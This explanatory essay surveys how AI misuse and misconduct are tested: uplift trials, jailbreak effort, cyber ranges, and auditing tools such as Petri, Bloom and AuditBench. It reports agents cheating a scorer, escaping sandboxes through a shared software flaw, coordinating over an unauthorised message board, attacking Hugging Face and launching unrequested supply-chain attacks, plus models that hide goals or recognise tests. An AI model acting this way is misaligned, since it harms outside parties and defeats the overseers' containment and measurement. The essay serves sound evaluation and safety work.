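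The phone company could reasonably use the benchmark to reject a model that fails 94.3% of the time when others fail less than 3%, but it shouldn't use it to choose between the two leading models, which fail 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. It could instead build its customer-service agent on each of those two, with the same identity check and tools, and have its AI attacker run 50 campaigns against each. If the attacker succeeded in eight campaigns against one and 20 against the other, the company would have a much better reason to choose the first.

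## Which tests suit biological, chemical and cyber misuse

Evaluators of biological, chemical and cyber misuse have to rely on proxies for the harm, whereas a phone company can let an attacker succeed against planted accounts. They can test whether the model has the relevant knowledge or skill, whether its safeguards hold, or whether a real person gets further with the model than without it.

To find out what a model can do, evaluators switch off its safeguards, because otherwise a low score might only mean that the model refused to answer. To test the safeguards, they leave them all on and try to bypass them. For an uplift study, they also need to recruit people.

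| Question | Safeguards during the test | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model have the knowledge or skill? | Off | Question sets, written laboratory protocols | Isolated challenges, simulated networks |
| Do its safeguards hold? | On | Expert red teaming, fixed sets of forbidden requests | The same |
| Does access help a person do harm? | Off, to measure the worst case | Laboratory trials with a control group | Trials with a control group, if the agent can't do the whole job alone |

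If an evaluator finds that a model's knowledge falls short of a good textbook, they can skip testing its safeguards, because it hardly matters how well those protect the knowledge. Evaluators can also largely assume that an open-weight model's safeguards will fail, since anyone can download and alter the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that basic techniques cheaply remove such a model's refusals.

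A model's capability is a poor guide to how well its safeguards resist attack. AISI compared models' scores on a general science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a Gray Swan competition, and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Evaluators therefore have to test both capability and safeguards.

### Knowledge tests in biology and chemistry

WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2024, covered knowledge that might help someone work towards a biological, chemical or cyber attack. It is now mostly of historical interest, because picking the right answer from a list is very different from helping someone whose experiment has failed. The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 asks about practical problems like this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts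 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

AISI has a private set of over 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By late 2025, the best model scored about 61% in biology, about 60% higher than the experts in relative terms, and models were catching up quickly in chemistry. On biology troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% and the best systems scored roughly 83%, a relative gap of almost 90%. Newer models have presumably improved on all of these scores.

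A knowledge test is most useful when the model does badly. If the model can't answer questions that an expert finds routine, it probably can't replace the expert, provided that the evaluators elicited its best performance. METR says companies used to rely on such results to help rule out the risk but no longer can, because models now beat experts on most of the benchmarks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

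### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence of how much models help novices comes from a trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges.

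Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got a goal, a stocked laboratory and an inventory that included materials they didn't need, but nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

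With only nine successes, the trial can't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so it includes both a large reduction and a large increase.

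Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps and compared how many people in each group reached each step. The share was larger in the AI group for 21 of the 22.

They also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a novice with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 28% would succeed with AI, though the interval allows anything from 15% to 52%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so I would put less weight on the 1.42 than on the upper limit.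 On this evidence, the models of mid-2025 probably did not triple a novice's chances at a typical task.

### What the benchmark scores did not predict

Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Before the results, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 27.0% of the AI group and 12.0% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. These forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do without the models and how much the models would help.

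One likely reason is that experts write the benchmark questions and phrase them as an expert would. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models frequently produced incorrect sequences and suggested the wrong materials. Participants with AI ordered their materials sooner than those without it but were no more likely to order the right ones.

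Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI had helped them less, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Studies that did not involve laboratory work have found larger effects. AISI asked non-experts to write experimental protocols for recovering a virus. Those with AI models had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible one, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds exaggerate the difference when success is common. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the rate. Scale Labs reports that novices with AI did better than trained experts on several benchmarks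 of computer-based biology tasks. The laboratory and non-laboratory studies had different participants and tasks, so comparing their results does not show that most of the uplift disappears in the laboratory.

The laboratory evidence isn't entirely consistent either. AISI found in its internal studies that novices who interacted more with a model during an experiment were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavy use and success in the cell task. Such a link would be weak evidence that the model helped, because keen participants may both ask more questions and work harder.

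### Why the result doesn't carry over to 2026 models

Most of the trial's models, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, are now several generations old, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial. The models' mistakes with DNA sequences were a large part of the problem, and Hong and colleagues point to newer biology tools that make far fewer. People are also getting better at using AI, and the participants had only four hours of training. The researchers therefore warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

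Researchers also can't use the rise in benchmark scores since the trial to update the uplift figure of 1.42, because nothing in the trial suggests that uplift rises in step with scores. They would need another trial to measure current uplift.

The trial may also overstate the danger in some respects, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The trial tested only novices. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, notes that it would be much harder to study whether AI helps expert teams design something new, partly because success is hard to define.

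Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is more than the $0.4 million METR estimates for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million it estimates for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. However, developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. METR suggests holding perhaps two trials a year and using benchmarks to check the models released in between. A company could then tighten its safeguards if a trial showed that a model was dangerous. This wouldn't work for open-weight models, because a company can't recall them.

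The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for uplift studies to come with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. The smaller the rise in success that counts as unacceptable, the larger the trial must be. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, a trial needs about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points. That is roughly the number Hong and colleagues had. Detecting a rise of five points would take more than 500 per group, so their trial of 153 people offers little reassurance to governments that would worry about a rise that small.

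### Expert hours as a measure of safeguards

AISI tested the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. In each case, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the system to answer a wide range of forbidden requests about biological misuse. Finding one took ten minutes on the earlier system, because a publicly known weakness still worked. On the later system it took more than seven hours and required a new method.

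Both attacks succeeded about equally well, so an attack success rate would have shown no progress. Measured by time, the effort required rose roughly 40-fold. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so it is more useful to measure how much work an attacker needs than whether a jailbreak exists.

Seven hours is less than a long working day, although AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The work also only has to be done once, and if somebody publishes the method, the next attacker may need only ten minutes. AISI counted whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or usable by a novice, so the time measures how strong the safeguards are rather than how much harm the answers could do.

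Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and progress elsewhere has been slower. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies contrasts about five hours for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI suggests that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to defend. Cyber knowledge has many legitimate uses, and someone fixing a security flaw may ask the same questions as someone exploiting it. A test of cyber safeguards should therefore also count the legitimate requests the system refuses.

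A more reliable version of this test would give several experts the same system and time limit, and would include those who failed in the results. Suppose five experts have 20 hours each. One succeeds after six hours, another after 11, and three don't succeed. The two who succeeded took 8.5 hours on average, but the median time for the whole group is more than 20 hours.

Fixed tests of safeguards can cover far more systems. *FORTRESS* (2025) tests safeguards against misuse relevant to national security and public safety. Gray Swan runs separate biological and chemical tests on 54 models and reports the chance that a single attack succeeds.

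| Model (November 2026) | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 5.7% |

If attempts were independent, a rate of 2.9% would give an attacker an even chance of at least one break within 24 tries. But a government can't use that to estimate how long a skilled team would need. One break may answer only one question, whereas AISI's experts were looking for a method that worked on nearly all of them. A developer might also ban an account that made 24 such attempts. The rates are still useful for comparing many models and for noticing when a new release is worse than the last.

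Both kinds of result can go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on its refusal test changed from one day to the next, which suggests that developers were adjusting their safeguards. The dollar costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cover chemical, biological and cyber misuse, but only for four models. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, evaluators have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or compare them between models.

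### From isolated challenges to simulated networks

The standard test of cyber skill is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level challenges in spring 2026. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

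Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, while a real attacker has to combine many steps. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed all the steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

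Nobody could have predicted these results from the isolated challenges. If each of the 32 steps had a 73% chance of success and one failure ended the attack, the model would finish about once in 24,000 attempts. In practice, many of the steps are easier than an expert-level challenge, and an agent that fails can try something else. But an agent can also do well on every separate skill and still lose track of a long operation, so a prediction based on isolated challenges could be too high or too low.

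AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The rise from three to six could easily be luck, since two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

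Meanwhile, AISI's isolated challenges were becoming too easy. Mythos Preview solved the six longest, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. It did so within the limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) that AISI sets to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate how long a task the models can handle. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on the ranges, and performance was still improving at that limit. Cyber results are therefore hard to interpret without the token budget, just as an ASR is hard to interpret without the number of tries.

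AISI's two ranges assume that the attacker is already inside the network, have no defenders, and do not penalise the model for setting off an alarm. Finishing one shows that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network, but not that it could get past a bank's security team. AISI plans to add active defences, which should also help it distinguish between the best models. In a more realistic test, AISI staff used several models to look for faults in a staging copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones in two weeks.

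Evaluators also have to read the transcripts, because an agent may get the flag by exploiting a flaw in the test. AISI warns that such cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, and The Decoder reports cheating rates of 7.8% to 14.1% of runs for five models.

The uplift question matters less in cyber than in biology. A person following a model's advice on a virus still has to do the laboratory work, and may fail. An agent on a network can carry out the steps itself, so testing the agent alone covers much of what a criminal would want from it. Trials with people are more useful when the person has to contribute something, such as the initial access that agents start with in AISI's ranges.

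### When the test itself is dangerous

A test of offensive cyber skill needs an agent that really tries to break into systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a cyber benchmark, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

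Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) initially reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the benchmark's answers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and give a fuller account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In a summary, Greenblatt says that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it.

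OpenAI had put about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them from each other and the outside world. The agents communicated anyway, through an unauthorised message board. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language summary of the investigation, reports more than 70,000 messages and files and says that 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

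OpenAI's technical report traces the problem to Artifactory, a software storage and distribution program that the agents could reach from their sandboxes. Agents had used it to communicate in May. In early July they compromised it and caused an outage. They then escaped through a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same program. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

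Evaluators can't rely on a sandbox because it has no known flaws, since these tests measure, among other skills, an agent's ability to find unknown ones. They need several independent barriers, so that finding one flaw doesn't let the agent out, and they should treat any service the sandboxes share as a possible exit. They also need someone to watch the agents during the run, with the authority to stop it. In this case, the unexpected communication in May would have been a good reason to pause.

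Running more agents raises the risk that at least one escapes. Suppose each agent had one chance in 1,000 of escaping, independently of the others. With 1,200 agents, the chance of at least one escape would be 70%. It may be higher if the agents share what they learn. Repeated runs measure a success rate more precisely, but evaluators have to weigh that benefit against the extra risk.

Containing agents can also make a test less realistic. Later that month, AISI tested agents with internet access and without the developers' cyber filters, because a capable attacker might have both advantages. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges. The attacks failed, and AISI knows of no harm. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security monitoring flagged it on 28 July.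 AISI has since tightened its security and says that work remains.

An evaluator who cuts off the internet will probably underestimate what an agent could do with it. A simulated internet inside the sandbox would preserve some realism, but it costs money to build and an agent may notice that it is fake. The phone company has an easier choice, because it can learn what it needs by attacking its own agent with planted data and has no good reason to run a frontier model's offensive tests on its own network.

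## Which tests suit misconduct by the model itself

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Tests for misconduct are meant to find behaviour like this, in which a model cheats, deceives its users or evades oversight without an attacker provoking it. Testers have to guess which situations might lead the model to misbehave, whereas in testing for prompt injection they can start from what an attacker would want.

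The behaviour may also be too rare to show up in a few hundred ordinary tasks. A model that recognises the test may behave well until the test is over, so even 50,000 runs without misconduct might be weak evidence of how it behaves afterwards.

### Tasks that nobody can complete honestly

Suppose the phone company rewards its customer-service agent for closing complaints. The agent might learn to mark complaints as resolved when they aren't, which is reward hacking, or cheating to score well. The company could test for this by writing 100 complaints that the agent can't resolve. Marking any of them as resolved is cheating, so a simple program can judge the results.

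The same idea works for coding agents. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had an auditing agent give the model debugging tasks that included an impossible test and tell it not to modify the tests. A model that changes the test anyway has cheated and disobeyed an instruction.

A fixed set of such scenarios is good for comparing models or checking an update. ODCV-Bench, for example, separated Claude Opus 4.6 from Grok 4.20 quite clearly. But a developer can train a model to pass a fixed set without making the model more honest elsewhere.

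People who read transcripts can find out what a model was trying to do, which a count of failures can't show. For example, investigators read the reasoning and messages of the agents that attacked Hugging Face and learned that the agents were trying to trick the scorer rather than steal the benchmark's answers. A developer would need a different fix for each motive.

However, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read those agents' 70,000 messages and files, at a minute each. Human investigators therefore need a way to choose which ones to read.

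### Petri, an auditor that invents the situation

Petri is an open-source tool that automates most of the work between a tester's idea and a transcript worth reading. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes how it works:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description in ordinary language of the situation to test. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays a user near the start of a manic episode and tries to get the target to support destructive plans.
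2. An auditor agent writes the target's instructions, invents tools for it and starts the conversation. The auditor plays the user and also makes up whatever the tools return, such as files or emails.
3. The auditor adapts to the target's replies. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, or write the opening words of the target's next reply.
4. A judge model picks out quotations from the transcript, then scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user or self-preservation.
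5. People read the most worrying transcripts and revise the seeds.

Anthropic's pilot ran 111 seeds on 14 target models. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each target. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds give the target a chance to misbehave. Anthropic calls the pilot "very provisional".

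The judges are only moderately reliable. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between its two sets of scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85. One judge, o4-mini, tended to give scores of either 1 or 10 and underrated worrying transcripts. GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models lower misalignment scores than the other judges did, which may reflect bias towards its own model family. Anthropic recommends checking the judge against a sample of human-reviewed transcripts.

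Auditor models also make errors. As an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused its role with the target's in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. In tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders, some auditors asked leading questions about which authorities should be told, so a target that then contacted the authorities may only have been following the auditor's suggestion.

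Some findings are also hard to interpret. A few target models tried to expose a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the water was harmless according to the documents. Anthropic suspects the models were partly playing a role in what looked like a story about a cover-up. A judge can record that the target contacted outsiders, but someone has to decide whether it would do so at a real company.

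Petri also depends on people to think of scenarios. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at producing variations on one. An auditing agent can therefore thoroughly test variations of a situation that a person has imagined, but it may miss a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought to test for.

### Bloom, which measures one behaviour

Once Petri has found a behaviour, a developer will want to know how common it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for measuring this. The tester supplies a description of one behaviour and, if available, some example transcripts. An agent writes an account of how the behaviour might appear, then invents scenarios that could elicit it. It runs these scenarios with the target, playing the user and the tools. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and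 a second judge summarises the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues measured it for four behaviours on 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of behaviour and model. The result resembles that of a customisable benchmark, except that Bloom normally writes new scenarios for each run. Testers who need identical items can reuse the same ones for single-message tests.

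To check the judge, the team labelled 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had 0.75. This is encouraging, but the 40 transcripts were spread over 12 behaviours, and three or four transcripts are too few to show much about how well the judge scores any one behaviour. The team had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these models' mistakes.

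A rank correlation can also hide an error in the elicitation rate. If a judge scored every transcript two points too high, the order would stay the same and the correlation could still be perfect, but every true 5 would become a 7 and count as misconduct. Gupta and colleagues checked for this kind of error and found that Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed best on very low and very high scores, and that the few large disagreements showed no pattern.

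They also tested Bloom on Claude models instructed to behave in ten odd ways. They hid the instructions from Bloom's agents and compared the results with those for the same models without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

The model that acts out the scenarios can change the result considerably. Gupta and colleagues tried several models in this role. For one quirk, the altered and ordinary models differed by about six points with most of them, but by only one point with GPT-5. A low elicitation rate may therefore mean that the target behaves well or that the tester used the wrong model to provoke it.

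### Searching for a planted flaw

Nobody knows how many flaws a real model has, so the share an audit finds is also unknown. To address this, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask someone else to find it.

In 2025, Anthropic asked an AI agent to find the hidden goal of a model that had learned to keep it secret, a task Anthropic had earlier given to teams of human researchers. Under realistic conditions the agent succeeded 13% of the time, and it often failed because it settled too early on a wrong idea. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Agents have an advantage over human teams as subjects for this kind of experiment because they can repeat it with no memory of the answer.

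Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test much broader in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, each in four versions of a Llama model, using different training methods. They then trained all 56 models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

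With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful extra tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that examine the target's internal calculations did less well, and one meant to make the target more honest reduced the rate to 22.3%.

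Giving the agent a set of Petri transcripts slightly lowered its success rate, to 30.9%, but changed which behaviours it found. It identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17, but its success with a planted concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's standard seeds, many of which concern high-stakes sabotage. Their result is a good reason to write seeds for the behaviours that matter in a particular product.

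Anthropic ran another experiment with a person in charge. Researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. A human auditor and an auditing agent together examined these models and two harmless ones without knowing which were which. intelligibberish's *Anthropic Proves It Can Catch AI Saboteurs* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, reports that the auditor and agent together caught all three sabotaging models, while the agent alone caught one.

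| Who searched | What was hidden | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's investigator agent | One model's secret goal | 13% of attempts |
| Many such agents combined | The same goal | 42% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues' agent, chat only | One behaviour in each of 56 models | 35.5% of attempts |
| The same agent with its best tool | The same behaviours | 58.0% of attempts |
| A person working with an agent | Three saboteurs among five models | Three of three |
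| An agent alone | The same saboteurs | One of three |

The saboteur result supports keeping people involved, but it comes from one auditor and five models. An auditor who knew there were three saboteurs and guessed at random would pick all three one time in ten. The saboteurs also did not hide their behavior, so the experiment tested whether an audit catches an obvious problem.

*AuditBench* shows that how well an auditing tool works depends on how well the model conceals its behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It was little better than ordinary chat on models that had learned from examples and then had the stronger training against confession. Nobody knows which of these a naturally occurring flaw would resemble. The agent also knew that every model had something to find, whereas a real auditor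 has to consider that there may be nothing to find.

### Astra's unrequested attacks

The UK AI Security Institute found a serious kind of misconduct by giving a model a realistic job. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The targets were simulated, and Astra ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

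The simulation gave Astra a goal and a way to reach it by attacking an outsider's software, then recorded what Astra did. If a question set had asked Astra whether it may make such an attack to finish a job, Astra might well have given the right answer, because it could tell from the question that the attack was a problem. The simulation also tested whether Astra could carry the attack through many steps, which no single answer can show.

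OpenAI says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, finds the contrast with the independent results "unintentionally comical". OpenAI's claim and the independent results can both be true, because OpenAI used different tests and AISI's figure depends on skill as well as willingness. Suppose Sol attempted a supply chain attack in 30% of runs and completed one in five of those attempts, while Astra attempted one in 36% of runs and completed four in five. The completion rates would be 6% and 29%, although the models were almost equally willing. To separate willingness from skill, evaluators have to report attempts as well as completed attacks.

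Whether chance could explain the gap also depends on the number of runs. The percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model, with Astra completing 14 attacks and Sol three. If those were the counts, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

An evaluator also has to make the limits clear to the agent, or a misunderstanding may look like misconduct. In AISI's July tests, where agents strayed onto the live internet, the instructions named several systems as out of scope but didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. According to OpenAI, AISI thinks this omission may have contributed. An attack on a system is much stronger evidence of misconduct if the agent was clearly told not to attack it than if the agent had to guess what was allowed.

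### Models that recognise a test

Suppose a model never cheats on tasks it recognises as tests but cheats on 10% of all others. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the tester will measure a cheating rate of 2%. More runs will make that estimate more precise but won't correct the underestimate.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often the model says, in its answer or its written reasoning, that it is probably in a test. This misses any suspicion the model doesn't express. Testers can instead show a finished transcript to a model and ask how realistic it looks. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests, so these ratings are also unreliable.

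They prefer a measure called the realism win rate. A judge model sees a test transcript next to a real one and has to pick the real one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly picks the test, so 50% means it can't tell them apart. The measure doesn't show what the target believed, but if a capable judge can't spot the test, the target probably can't either.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card for the model (2026), it frequently said that it was being tested, so Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. The decision was sensible, since a model that behaves well only in tests would have produced much the same transcripts as one that always behaves well.

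Evaluation awareness may also make a model behave worse. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation may attack a system because it assumes nobody will get hurt. Willison quotes AISI as being unsure how far the model in its July incident recognised that it was acting against real people. So misconduct in a test is not conclusive either, although it is usually more informative than good behaviour.

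Fixed scenarios are probably the easiest for a model to recognise as tests, because it may have seen them in training and the tester can't adjust them during the run. Auditing agents can vary the scenario, but details may still reveal that it is a test. For example, some of Petri's invented messages were dated 2024, which a newer model could recognise as past. Human testers write more natural messages but find it just as hard to stage a believable shutdown or fraud. Reading transcripts of real use avoids most of this problem, but it means waiting for the misconduct to happen.

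### Making tests more like real use

Developers of auditing agents reply that they can make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and revised the seeds to include more background and less obvious temptations. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced stated evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. If the cheating model above recognised 47.3% fewer tests, its measured cheating rate would rise from 2% to about 5.8%, still well short of 10%.

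In the more realistic scenarios, several models took less drastic action on their own initiative, apparently because they didn't notice temptations that now appeared later and among ordinary material. A tester could mistake this for better behaviour, so it helps to check in the transcripts whether the target saw the temptation.

Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code to build its scenarios from. In 50 audits for reward hacking, the average realism win rate, which is how often the judge failed to spot the test, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge still spotted the test about two thirds of the time.

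Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat significantly more or less in the more realistic audits. This might mean that evaluation awareness has little effect on this kind of cheating, or that the tests were still too easy to recognise, since a model could misbehave only when it is almost certain that it isn't being tested. The evidence that realism reduces awareness is therefore much better than the evidence that it changes the measured rate of misconduct.

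Realistic details don't always make an audit more realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose individual messages were hard to distinguish from those of real users, but giving it to Petri's auditor didn't make long audits about sycophancy more realistic. A conversation can develop unrealistically even when its individual messages are believable.

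Some scenarios look like tests no matter how well the tester builds them. Kissane and colleagues found a realism win rate near zero for a scenario in which the target could prevent its own shutdown, even with real prompts and tools. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and tools raised it only to 19.3%. Their judge was also suspicious of real conversations in which users had asked for something harmful.

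For tests of ordinary work, Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which Anthropic says can run a test inside the same software that surrounds the model in real use. Anthropic has also handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that a company whose models are being compared no longer controls it.

Developers can also base tests on records of real work. For Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. If a tester found no misconduct in that many independent tasks, they could be 95% confident that the rate on similar work was below about one in 18,000. The phone company could do the same on a smaller scale by replaying old complaints, with customers' details removed, and checking which ones its agent falsely marks as resolved. But few ordinary coding tasks or complaints give a model the chance to resist a shutdown or sabotage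 its developer. Testers still have to invent those situations, which are the easiest for a model to recognise as tests.

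## What evaluators gain and risk by sharing comparisons

If a company finds that its auditing agent misses some kinds of misconduct, it can hire people to look for them. Other companies using the same agent will continue to overlook that misconduct unless someone tells them what the agent misses.

Sharing comparisons also saves work, since a second team needn't spend a month learning that a set of stock requests never tests an agent's inbox. Teams that run the same tests can check whether they score the same behaviour the same way. An evaluator with a small budget can choose a tool from other people's results instead of trying several. But a shared result is only useful if others can tell whether the comparison was fair, so evaluators also have to share how they ran the tests and under what conditions.

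### Areas of mutual interest

*The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, argues that competing companies sometimes have more reason to share test results than to keep them to themselves. It uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest, and gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on safety information and standards. It includes some risk evaluations in these areas because an AI accident at one company would damage the others too.

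The 2026 edition defines the areas more cautiously, as research and information that developers have "minimal downside risks in collaborating on". A comparison of red-teaming tools might meet the first definition but not the second. A developer could learn a lot from sharing one and still suffer if the results showed how easily people broke its own model.

The 2025 edition also says that a company that finds a new system could help criminals around the world may want to tell others so that they can prepare. But Tegmark and colleagues warn that it could be sensitive to share techniques that go beyond testing a system and bring out more dangerous capabilities in it. The matching passage in the 2026 edition doesn't repeat this warning; it calls better evaluations of dangerous capabilities a shared global interest and says the work may be critical within months. The warning still matters for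 comparisons of red-teaming tools, because the winner is usually the tool that gets the most harmful behaviour out of the target.

A companion report to the 2026 edition, on managing the risks of AI agents, recommends that model developers attack the model before release and that agent developers keep red teaming the agent as its abilities change. It also recommends that the company deploying the agent test its connections to other software, and that independent evaluators test it in changing environments that resemble real use. For judging test results, the report cites Anthropic's advice to use a fixed rule where possible, a language model where necessary and a person where the result needs more checking.

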